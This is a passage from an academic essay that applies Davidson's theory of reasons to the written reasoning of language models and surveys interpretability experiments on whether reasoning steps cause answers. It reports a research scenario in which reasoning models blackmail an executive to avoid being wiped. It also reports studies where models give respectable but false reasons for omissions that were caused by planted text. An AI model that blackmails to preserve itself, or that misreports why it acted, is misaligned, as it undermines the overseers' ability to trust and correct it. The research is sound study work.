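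On Davidson's argument, we still have to find out case by case whether a stated reason caused the act, and the wording of the reason won't help. In *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, D'Oro stresses that a justification has the same logical form whether someone uses it beforehand to decide or afterwards to explain. Her example is Maria, who cycles to work, perhaps to protect the environment or perhaps to lose weight. "Cycling is better for the environment" supports the trip equally well whether Maria thought of it before buying the bicycle or made it up last week to impress a colleague. The same difficulty arises with the reasons a language model writes.

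A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the distinction is of little use to Maria if she can't tell which of her reasons makes her cycle. She could test herself by seeing whether she still cycles after losing the weight, but by then cycling may be a habit. Her memory of why she started may also have changed to suit the person she would like to be.

This reply is convincing when people know their reasons no better than an observer does. Findings by Morris and colleagues suggest that people often do know them better, at least for simple choices between options with clear attributes. Nobody has shown the same for mixed motives like Maria's, where one answer is more flattering than the other. But other people can use the distinction even when she can't. If her employer wants more staff to cycle, it matters whether concern for the environment gets people to cycle or only appears in their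 explanations. The employer can find out by trying different appeals on different groups.

### Justifications that cause later acts

A reason that someone makes up after an act cannot have caused that act, but it may cause a later one. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which participants took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it. The experimenters told some of them that the research was very important, and gave others little reason beyond idle curiosity. Those given the poor reason learned better the second time and showed weaker physical reactions to the shocks. The usual explanation is that they justified their decision to continue by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. But they did not report significantly less pain, so if they did justify the decision this way, they may have done so unconsciously.

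As more direct evidence, Haidt mentions that making people search for reasons for their attitudes can temporarily change those attitudes. Suppose Jess visits the hospital on Tuesday purely out of habit and tells a nurse that she came because her father is ill. That is not why she came, but saying it may make her think about how lonely he must be, and on Thursday, when no habit would take her there, she may go to keep him company. Her father's illness would be her reason for going on Thursday partly because she had wrongly given it as her reason on Tuesday.

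## Whether a written reasoning step can play the part of a reason

Jess was wrong when she told the nurse on Tuesday that she had come because her father was ill, but giving that reason could still affect what she did on Thursday. What a language model writes affects its later output much more directly, because even a sentence that only justifies a decision already made is an input to everything that follows.

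A model is asked whether the train that leaves at 14:10 and takes 55 minutes will arrive before three. It writes "so the train arrives at 15:05" and then answers "no". If the step expresses a reason in Davidson's sense, something in the model must correspond to a pro-attitude and a belief. The step resembles part of the belief, since it gives an arrival time that makes "no" the correct answer, but it leaves out the pro-attitude, wanting to answer correctly. People leave out the want too, as the sailor did when she explained why she was easing the front sail, but we assume that she had it. We can't take that for granted with a model.

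### What carries over from people to models

The causal side of Davidson's argument applies well to written reasoning steps. Two steps can support an answer equally well even though only one of them affected it, just as Amelie had two reasons for going to Chicago but acted on only one. Researchers can also rerun a model from the same point as often as they like, which they can't do with a human action such as Jess leaving the house at four o'clock.

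Jess's reason can cause her to act without her putting it into words, whereas a reasoning step consists of words. If deleting "so the train arrives at 15:05" doesn't change what the model writes next, the model may still have worked out the arrival time in its activations and used it. The experiment would show that the sentence had no effect, but it wouldn't rule out an effect of the arrival time itself.

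An earlier sentence almost certainly has *some* effect on later text. In the standard design, attention gives every earlier token a weight above zero, so changing one token slightly changes the activations after it, and with them the probabilities of later tokens. Even a stray comma has this effect, so what matters is the effect's size. A reasoning step matters little if removing it lowers the probability of "no" from 0.97 to 0.96, but a great deal if the probability falls to 0.50.

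Even if a reasoning step has a large effect on what the model writes next, that effect might have little to do with the step's meaning. For example, the word "so" might make the model more likely to stop reasoning and answer, whatever words come after it.

### What else the answer depends on

A step produces an answer only under certain background conditions, just as a struck match lights only if there is oxygen. These conditions include the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns text into activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish the weights, which store what a model has learned, from its temporary activations. In Dretske's terms, the weights are a structuring cause, like Jess's upbringing. They help explain why an arrival time after three leads to "no".

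Which answer a step supports also depends on the prompt. If the user had asked about arriving before 15:30, the same step would have supported "yes". Earlier reasoning can make an answer likely before the step appears. Once the model has written that 14:10 plus 50 minutes is 15:00, and that the journey takes longer than 50 minutes, it is already likely to answer "no".

Activations can carry information that the model never puts into words, so the prompt can influence the answer without going through the written step. A model might in effect have computed "no" while processing the question. The step would then be like Jess's thought of her father when she was already on the bus.

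Sampling is also random, so a model will sometimes write "yes" even after a step that clearly supports "no", and a single changed answer proves little. Researchers have to compare many rollouts (complete continuations sampled from the same point) with and without the change to the step.

### Beliefs and desires in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a system must have both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act in order to have beliefs and desires. They think the evidence for representations is strong. They cite Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a model's activations, identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

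The probe might have found information that the model never used. To check, the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to fit it, which showed that the representation affected its predictions.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act, and leave open whether language models have them. They cite a bargaining game in which an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously been the player receiving them, which suggests some ability to plan around another player. But small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variation.

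The case is stronger for language agents, programs that combine a language model with stored records of observations, goals and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a "memory stream" of English sentences, and the program feeds the important ones to the model, which writes the agent's plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into the plan.

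Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence to that effect, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence of the form "You desire that...". Both parts of a primary reason, the belief and the desire, could then exist in writing. The sentences also influence what the agent does, because the program is built to use them. Without the sentence about the party, the agent would presumably have had no reason to send invitations.

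A step in a thinking block also stays in the text and affects what comes next, but it is a weaker candidate for a belief because reasoning models write down guesses, suppositions and sums that they later reject. "Suppose the train is ten minutes late" doesn't express a belief that it is late, and the block's layout doesn't separate such sentences from conclusions.

Functionalists would look at the causal role of the model's internal states. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that a state with the same causal role as a belief is a belief, whether in a brain or a computer, and that current reasoning models already respond to reasons in a weak sense. Part of the evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found an internal workspace in Claude models where much of the work on multi-step problems takes place before the model writes anything. If the model's beliefs are in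 that workspace, a written step might express one of them or misreport it.

### Davidson's doubts about machines

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak tree, although the cat has gone up a maple. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, but Davidson argues that to have a thought about a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. He holds that beliefs, desires and intentions come "only as a matched set".

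Something may also have no beliefs or desires even if talk of them helps us to explain what it does. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's movements by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson replies that the desire belonged to the people who designed the missile.

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, applies similar reasoning to computers. A computer can display the information that a flight leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it doesn't know what a flight is or where Turin is. A chess computer doesn't want to win, because wanting to win requires a general idea of winning and other desires that can compete with the desire to win. Davidson accepts that such machines can contain representations of information and even of goals, but he denies that we can interpret them as *having* the information or the goals until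 they have much more of the human pattern.

This objection has less force against language models. Unlike a chess computer, a language model can discuss Turin, air travel and the days of the week at length. Davidson also held that only creatures with language can think. He argued that having beliefs requires understanding that a belief can be false, and he could see no way to acquire that idea except by communicating with others, though he admitted he could not prove this last step. His argument would exclude the dog, but it is much less clear that it excludes a language model, which can hold conversations.

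Davidson's other requirement, that a speaker's words be connected to the world by the right kind of history, is harder for language models to meet. To mean something by "dog", for example, a speaker normally needs a history that includes dogs. Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine can think by seeing whether its typed answers could pass for a person's. Davidson objects in "Turing's Test" (1990) that typed answers do not show how the machine's words are connected to things in the world. A programmer might have made those connections and given the machine only rules for relating words to other words. Davidson even denies thoughts to an exact physical copy of himself created by lightning in a swamp, because the copy would seem to recognise his friends without ever having met them. Davidson sees no reason in principle why a machine could not think, if it had learned from its own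 dealings with the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar worry by arguing that cats cause people to write about cats and the resulting text shapes the model's activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. Davidson had already granted that somebody's knowledge of dogs must have played a role in the history of a computer that can identify dogs, but he doubted that this was enough for the computer to know anything about them. He was imagining a computer that someone had programmed for the task, and it is unclear what he would have said about one that had learned from millions of descriptions. He conceded that he could not say exactly what history is necessary.

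In *Davidson on Turing*, Kuczynski rejects causal contact as a general requirement for thought, arguing that it is part of having some concepts but not a precondition of being rational. If so, a model might be able to add 55 minutes to 14:10 without ever having had causal contact with a train.

More data may not end the dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein expect access to a model's activations to make the question easier for philosophers who think beliefs are internal states with a certain role. But Davidson thought we could know everything about a machine's program and physics and still not know what it was thinking. In his view, we would still have to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's, by finding it largely rational by our own standards.

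### Asking about causes without settling the rest

We can find out whether a reasoning step influenced an answer without first deciding whether the model has beliefs. An engineer can likewise establish that heat made a missile turn by moving the heat source, without deciding whether the missile has desires. Woodward's conditions on an intervention do not mention beliefs.

Even if the model means nothing by a reasoning step, we can ask whether the step affects the answer *through its meaning*, because the sentence has a meaning in English and the answer may depend on it. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related distinction with the example of someone who recites French sentences without knowing French. Whether the sentences have a meaning when he recites them is a separate question from whether he has beliefs and desires. Suppose that Davidson was right and the model means nothing by "the train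 arrives at 15:05". English speakers still understand the sentence, so they can change the time in it and see whether the answer changes.

The two questions are also independent in the other direction. A model with real beliefs could still write steps that made no difference to its answers, as Maria could sincerely say that she cycles for the environment and be wrong. If a step affects the answer but the model has no attitudes, the step plays the causal role that C2 assigns to a reason, but it is not part of a primary reason as C1 defines one.

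### A test of content

We can test whether an effect depends on content by changing the step in two ways. First, we change what the step says and keep its form as close as possible to the original. Then we reword the original step without changing what it says. The invented figures below give the probability of answering "no" for two imaginary models.

| Step in the reasoning | Model that follows content | Model that follows wording |
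|---|---|---|
| "So the train arrives at 15:05." | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "So the train arrives at 14:55." | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| "It gets in at five past three." | 0.96 | 0.55 |

It also matters whether the change in the answer fits the new content. If the false arrival time had made the model answer with a poem, the effect would be large, but the new content would not support it. Peacocke and Bishop proposed a similar condition for action, which requires that what a person does match what the intention is about.

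If many differently worded sentences lead a model to answer "no", and all they have in common is that they put the arrival after three, then their shared meaning explains the answer better than the wording of any one of them. This holds even though a sentence can influence a model only through its tokens, which a sceptic might take to show that every effect is really an effect of wording. Similarly, Yablo's pigeon always pecked at some particular shade of red, but the redness explained the pecking.

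The test can also mislead us. When the step gives 14:55, the model might correct the time to fit the journey time and answer "no" as before. The answer would then be the same because the model had responded to the step's content. Researchers therefore need to read the text between the changed step and the answer, or change a detail that the earlier text doesn't determine.

An experiment in Jia (2026), *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, illustrates the first half of the test well. Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max, chose among four actions in 120 invented situations. In each, one field in the prompt, such as a reason, a corrected memory or a prohibition, determined the right action. Both models chose correctly every time, whether they saw the full description or only the decisive field. Without that field, the best score for either model was 20.8%, about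 what guessing would achieve, and it came when the prompt gave only how often each action tended to be right. With only the surrounding details, the figure was 3.3%.

Jia then replaced the decisive field with one from another situation that called for a different action. GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong field 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. Changing the field's content while keeping its form therefore often changed the action to match. A misleading suggestion elsewhere in the prompt had no such effect, though adding a suggestion is not the same as rewording the field itself.

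The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the decisive field contained the code for the action. A model could succeed by copying that code, much as a person can obey a note that reads "press B" without considering why. Inferring "no" from an arrival time takes at least one more step than copying.

Jia also used a related measure, of how closely a model's choices followed the relevant information, on a more realistic task. Six models read 300 reports of software problems and named the files that needed changing. When the measure was added to other predictors, forecasts of which attempts would succeed rose from 0.873 to 0.935 on a standard accuracy score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But following the relevant information may not have caused the success, since a model that does so may simply be better at the task in other ways.

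Jia explicitly makes no claim about the causal status of the models' reasoning. In the four-action experiment, the decisive field was part of the prompt, and the models had not written it. To learn whether a model's own steps matter, researchers have to let it start reasoning, change a sentence it has written, and compare what it writes next with and without the change.

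## Measuring what one step changes in the text that follows

Suppose a model has written "so the train arrives at 15:05", and a researcher wants to know what difference that sentence made. The quickest test is to stop the model right after the sentence, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and measure the probability of "no". The researcher then repeats the test with the model stopped just before the sentence. If the probability is 0.60 before the sentence and 0.97 after it, the sentence made the model much more likely to answer "no".

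### Ways to intervene on a step

Researchers can also change a step before forcing an answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step and checks whether the forced answer changes. The paper calls a step "true thinking" if the answer depends on it and "decorative" if it makes almost no difference.

Forcing the model to answer right after a step cuts off the text that the step would have led to. A sentence such as "let me count the minutes left before three" may decide which sum the model does next, but it can have little effect on an answer the model has to give before doing that sum.

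Resampling avoids this problem. The researcher deletes the sentence, has the model write a replacement and continue to the end, repeats this many times, and compares the results with rollouts that keep the original sentence. This comes close to meeting Woodward's conditions on an intervention, because the model samples the replacement at random, with probabilities set by the preceding text. As in a randomised trial, nothing else that influences the answer can have determined the selection. But resampling takes a lot of compute, and the replacement often says the same thing as the original. Even when it doesn't, the model may make the deleted point later, which can make the point look unimportant when it isn't.

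A researcher with access to the model's internals can instead leave the sentence in place and block attention to it, so that later tokens get no information from it directly. Because the rest of the text stays the same, this isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another. It misses indirect effects, since if the model has already repeated "15:05" further down, later tokens can still get the time from there. The model was also never trained with such gaps, so blocking attention may itself make it behave oddly.

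Finally, researchers can separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the prompt by transplanting the reasoning into another prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with 40 multiple-choice questions. They took reasoning that a model had written after a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and pasted it under the same question without the hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The rise was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. But a transplant tests a whole stretch of text at once, so it gives only a rough idea of which steps mattered.

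### Counterfactual importance

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied forced answers, resampling and blocked attention to the same reasoning traces. The main model had 14 billion weights and had learned to reason from the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one trace that reached the right answer and one that did not. These 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers sampled 100 rollouts at each sentence.

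Let $S_i$ be the sentence under test. In one set of rollouts, the model continues from the text up to and including $S_i$, which gives a distribution of final answers $A_{S_i}$. In the other set, the text stops just before $S_i$. The model writes a new sentence $T_i$ and carries on from there, which gives the distribution $A'_{S_i}$. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

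The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that only replacements with a different meaning count. Bogdan and colleagues measured the similarity of sentences with a program that turns them into lists of numbers, giving similar sentences similar lists. They treated two sentences as different if their similarity was below 0.8, the median for all pairs of originals and replacements.

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If answer $a$ has probability $p(a)$ without the sentence and $q(a)$ with it, then

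$$D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that a model only ever gives two answers to some problem. They split 50/50 without the sentence and 90/10 with it. The divergence is then

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

where the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Now suppose that 80% of the replacements merely repeat what the original sentence said, and that nobody filters them out. Those rollouts split 90/10, as if the sentence were still there, and the other 20% split 50/50. Together they give the favoured answer a probability of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$, and the divergence falls to

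$$0.82\ln\frac{0.82}{0.9} + 0.18\ln\frac{0.18}{0.1} \approx 0.03 \text{ nats}$$

The sentence matters as much as before but now looks about 17 times less important. With 100 rollouts on each side, a gap as large as the one between 82 and 90 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so a researcher might well conclude that the sentence had no effect.

In this example, the filter leaves only 20 of the 100 replacements. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when very few remain, for example fewer than ten.

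The divergence also doesn't show which answer a step made more likely. A sentence that moved the split from 50/50 to 10/90 would score 0.51 too. The score therefore measures how much a step matters, but we need to look at the answers to see whether they moved the way the step's content would suggest.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much one sentence raises the probability of another. One problem was to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A sentence stating a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39, an effect that clearly fits the content of the plan.

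### Plans and calculations

Forcing answers and resampling gave different results about which sentences matter most. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer after each sentence, calculations shifted the answers more than any other common type of sentence. With resampling, calculations scored lower, and the common types that scored highest were sentences that set out a plan and sentences that expressed uncertainty or went back over earlier work. Resampling gave the same pattern in a second model with 8 billion weights.

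These results are compatible. Once the model has a plan to convert a number to decimal, it will probably do the arithmetic whatever its next sentence is, so replacing one line of working seldom changes the conclusion. But the reasoning could still depend on that line. If someone took away Jess's reason for going to the hospital and the ward restored it by ringing again five minutes later, she would still go, but it would be wrong to infer that her reason made no difference.

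Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling each time the deleted idea reappears, until it no longer does. In their scenario, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail. Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" usually disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them permanently changed the distribution of outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the divergence scale. For two outcomes that are about equally likely, 0.003 nats corresponds to a shift of roughly four percentage points. So a model can write that it wants to survive and then blackmail Kyle, even though it would have blackmailed him about as often without writing that.

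Macar and colleagues do not treat this as proof that self-preservation played no part, since something in the activations could have had that effect without being written down. They also found that sentences setting out a plan had more influence than statements about survival. That comparison is less reliable because their stricter measure keeps only rollouts in which the idea never reappears. A model that goes on to blackmail Kyle will usually write down a plan to do so at some point, so keeping only the rollouts without such a plan selects for ones that ended differently, whether or not the original sentence had any effect.

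Blocking attention gave a different ranking again. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the token probabilities changed in every later sentence. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They also found that some sets of attention scores concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and that these sentences tended to have more effect on later text as measured by resampling, with an average correlation of 0.22.

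The researchers consider the agreement substantial, given that resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking attention leaves out. But a rank correlation of 0.2 is still modest, since it means one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The methods provide better evidence that planning sentences matter in general than that a particular sentence mattered on a particular occasion, and Davidson's claims about reasons were of the second kind.

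The closer agreement at short distances fits a result from Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They altered the activations at the end of one written step and looked for changes at later steps. In the small models they tested, on chains of up to six steps, each step mostly affected the next one.

### How many bits?

Bogdan and colleagues illustrate their methods with the problem of how many binary digits are needed to write the number 66666 in base 16, which uses sixteen digits instead of ten. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the obvious calculation is 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 becomes 0110 in binary, and a zero at the front of a number doesn't count.

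The model at first heads towards an answer of 20. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of rollouts that reach the right answer steadily declines. In sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal, and the share rises sharply. If the model is forced to answer at that point, it never answers correctly because it has not done the conversion yet, so forcing an answer misses the change.

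The rest of the trace follows from this decision. The model converts the number to decimal, getting 419,430, and calculates that this needs 19 binary digits. It then finds the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, checks the arithmetic, and explains in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. Blocking attention shows some of the links. Sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the answer of 20, strongly affects sentence 43, where the conflict comes up, and the explanation in sentence 66.

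Sentence 13 proposes converting to decimal, which is a sensible way to check the answer but does not favour 19 over 20. The sentence therefore did a great deal to cause the final answer without being a reason for it. The arithmetic that follows does justify 19, but much of it was probably going to appear once the model had chosen the method.

### Planted reasons

If researchers write a step themselves, they know what they have changed. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." For each question, there was an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for this one. The researchers planted a sentence in the thinking block with an instruction to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. Some reasons were plausible, for instance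 that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as that the model must avoid Einstein because he is a human and it hates humans.

The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. An answer counted as disclosure if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The experiment produced 45,000 lists and 30,000 explanations.

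| Model | Includes item, nothing planted | Includes item, extreme reason | Includes item, plausible reason | Discloses extreme reason | Discloses plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text clearly changed the lists in line with its content. It is less clear that the *reason* in it contributed to the change. Each hint also contained an instruction to avoid the item, and in two of the three models, hatred of humans was at least as effective as the plausible reason. The extreme hints were also more insistent, with capital letters and an extra "NO Einstein". A hint with the instruction but no reason would have helped to separate the effect of the reason from that of the instruction.

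When asked for an explanation, the models usually gave a different reason, such as wanting a more diverse range of fields. Like the shoppers with the identical stockings, they cited a respectable reason instead of what had influenced them, though here the influence was written in the model's own thinking block. One model's explanation did mention that its private "think" section contained an emotionally charged instruction to avoid Einstein, so at least in that case the model could still read the planted text.

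The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked their question after all 30,000 lists with planted text, including those that still contained the item. Between a quarter and almost half of DeepSeek-R1's lists still contained it, and a model that did mention Einstein has no omission to explain. This cannot account for the low rate for Qwen3-8B, which left the item out more than 92% of the time after an extreme hint and disclosed the reason in only 1% of cases.

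In a case study, the model treated the omission as its own decision only when the hint was in the thinking block. When the researchers put the same kind of hint in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user.

### One sentence against a model's preference

Hao and colleagues put their sentence at the start of the reasoning, before the model had worked anything out. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested what one sentence can do when the model already leans towards an answer. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. At each turn it reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down.

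The researchers stopped it at 240 points in its reasoning and forced a choice, which gave a probability for each move. They then added a sentence in which the model seems to check the grid again and concludes that the correct move is the one currently in second place. In 201 of the cases, this was not the move that the model had eventually made in the original run. The results for these cases depended on how probable that eventual move already was:

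| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Forced choice switches to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the model's preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so adding text does not by itself explain the effect. A sentence supporting the move the model already preferred raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

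The size of a step's effect therefore depends on the circumstances, as it did with Jess's reason. The sentence was somewhat less effective against a confident preference, even after the researchers controlled for its position in the trace, since confidence tends to grow as reasoning goes on.

Two features of the test make the switch rates hard to interpret. The sentence named the move, so the model could have copied it, as in Jia's experiment. A control such as "the correct move is not LEFT" would have helped. The model also had to answer immediately, so it couldn't check the grid and reject the suggestion. We don't know how many switches would have remained after a few more sentences of reasoning.

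In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues paired the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave the move that went with the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, and the move that went with the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the choice in 5.8% of cases. Steering the activations at the end of the reasoning towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change of the same size did. In these experiments, swapping the written reasoning affected the model's choice much more than steering the activations did, though other ways of editing the activations might have worked better.

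### Text the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues object that experiments of this kind insert text the model would be unlikely to produce at that point, and that its response to such text may be a poor guide to how it uses its own. The objection has to be that models treat improbable sentences differently, since only the text itself, not who wrote it, affects what comes next.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found good evidence that chain-of-thought steps steer what a language model writes next, but not consistently. They gave gpt-oss-20b 256 additions of three-digit numbers, worked in a fixed format, and changed one digit in a step. If the model used that step, its next result should have changed to match, but on average it did so only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the total, the model gave the original total instead of the altered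 one about half the time.

This seems to suggest that much of the working did not affect the answer, but the wrong digit apparently led the model to rely less on the step that contained it. Kang and colleagues reran one of the intermediate sums while forcing the model to use attention patterns recorded from unaltered additions. The share of results that followed the altered digit rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from altered additions, the share was 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself produce the rise.

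In Woodward's terms, the change influenced the result by a second route, because it altered the number in the step and also signalled that something had gone wrong. Telling Jess that her father has gone home has a similar problem if the news also cheers her up. However, most of the other steps showed the pattern less strongly, and forcing an attention pattern on a model is also an unnatural intervention.

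When a model can keep writing after a step is altered, it often corrects the error explicitly. Kang and colleagues read 60 continuations of altered additions and found that 73.3% pointed out the error and corrected it, while 3.3% carried it through to a wrong total. The rest reached the right total without mentioning the error, sometimes by inventing an extra step to make the wrong number fit.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, saw similar recoveries on a much larger scale. They took problems that all nine of their models could solve and disrupted the reasoning in seven ways, for example by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models still got most answers right. But the Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the average length of the reasoning, even without counting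 the paragraph itself. Someone who looked only at the answers would have missed a very large effect on the text that followed.

Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other disruption, even though the paraphrase was supposed to preserve the content. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt about what came before, compared with under 8% after a paraphrase, and the models continued in the same more confident style. So a step's wording can matter as well as its content. But the paraphrase replaced all the reasoning up to that point, and rewording a single sentence would presumably have less effect.

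Macar and colleagues tested their objection in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that they wrote by hand, or took from other models or from the same model in a different context, had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that the model produced when they resampled at that exact point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the inserted sentence were not there after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. Part of the difference may come from the sentences' content, because the researchers matched them by general meaning and did not compare the same sentence in both conditions.

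These results mean that unnatural text often makes steps look less influential than they are. If the model gives the same answer after a number in a step is replaced with a wrong one, that is weak evidence that the original number had no effect.

The large effects that Hao and Okcu found, by contrast, come from sentences the model would hardly ever write at that point, such as one saying that the correct move is left when the model is 95% likely to go right. In the model's own reasoning, such a sentence normally follows others that have already made left the likely choice, so it changes little. The experiments show that one written sentence *can* overturn a strong preference in favour of what the sentence recommends, but they don't show how often a model's own sentences do so.

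Resampling is better suited to that question, but it can't replace the other methods. If a model has calculated that 14:10 plus 55 minutes is 15:05, nearly every sentence it might write next will be consistent with that time. To test how it would continue from 14:55, a researcher has to insert that time. If the model's answer is still "no", it may have detected the mistake, or the answer may have been determined before it wrote any of the working. Changing a single step doesn't distinguish these explanations.

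## Decisions made before the reasoning is written, and influences it leaves out

Without changing any text, researchers can look for signs that a model settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. A model computes activations from the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its reasoning, and a probe trained on those activations may be able to predict what the model will do.

### Predicting a tool call

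In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried this on the simple decision of whether to call a tool. A tool is an outside function, such as a weather lookup, that a model uses by writing its name and settings. They mainly studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. For some requests, none of the available tools is useful, so the model should not call one.

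The researchers let each model reason and act, and recorded whether it called a tool. They then trained a probe to predict this from the model's activations just before the first reasoning token. On requests not used in training, the probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The paper says the probe detects the decision with "very high confidence", but a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that the model was 90% sure or that the probe was right 90% of the time.

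Probes trained on activations from about 5% of the way through the reasoning did noticeably worse, and probes trained on activations from the end were nearly perfect. The decision predicted before the reasoning matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time. With only two options, some of that agreement would be expected by chance.

Even a perfect probe would not prove that the model had already decided. If a user asks about the weather in Quintana Roo and the prompt describes a weather tool, anyone reading the prompt can predict a tool call. The probe may only detect that the tool suits the request, which is a reason to call it but not yet a decision to. Similarly, a neighbour who hears that Jess's father is in intensive care can predict, before Jess has thought about it, that she will visit him.

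### Pushing the decision the other way

To find out whether these activations affect the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered them. They averaged the activations from before the reasoning over cases that ended in a tool call, did the same for the other cases, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction $v$, which they added to the model's activations $h$ at one layer:

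$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. The test for each direction used 100 new requests on which the model had originally made the opposite choice. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and requests | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
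|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

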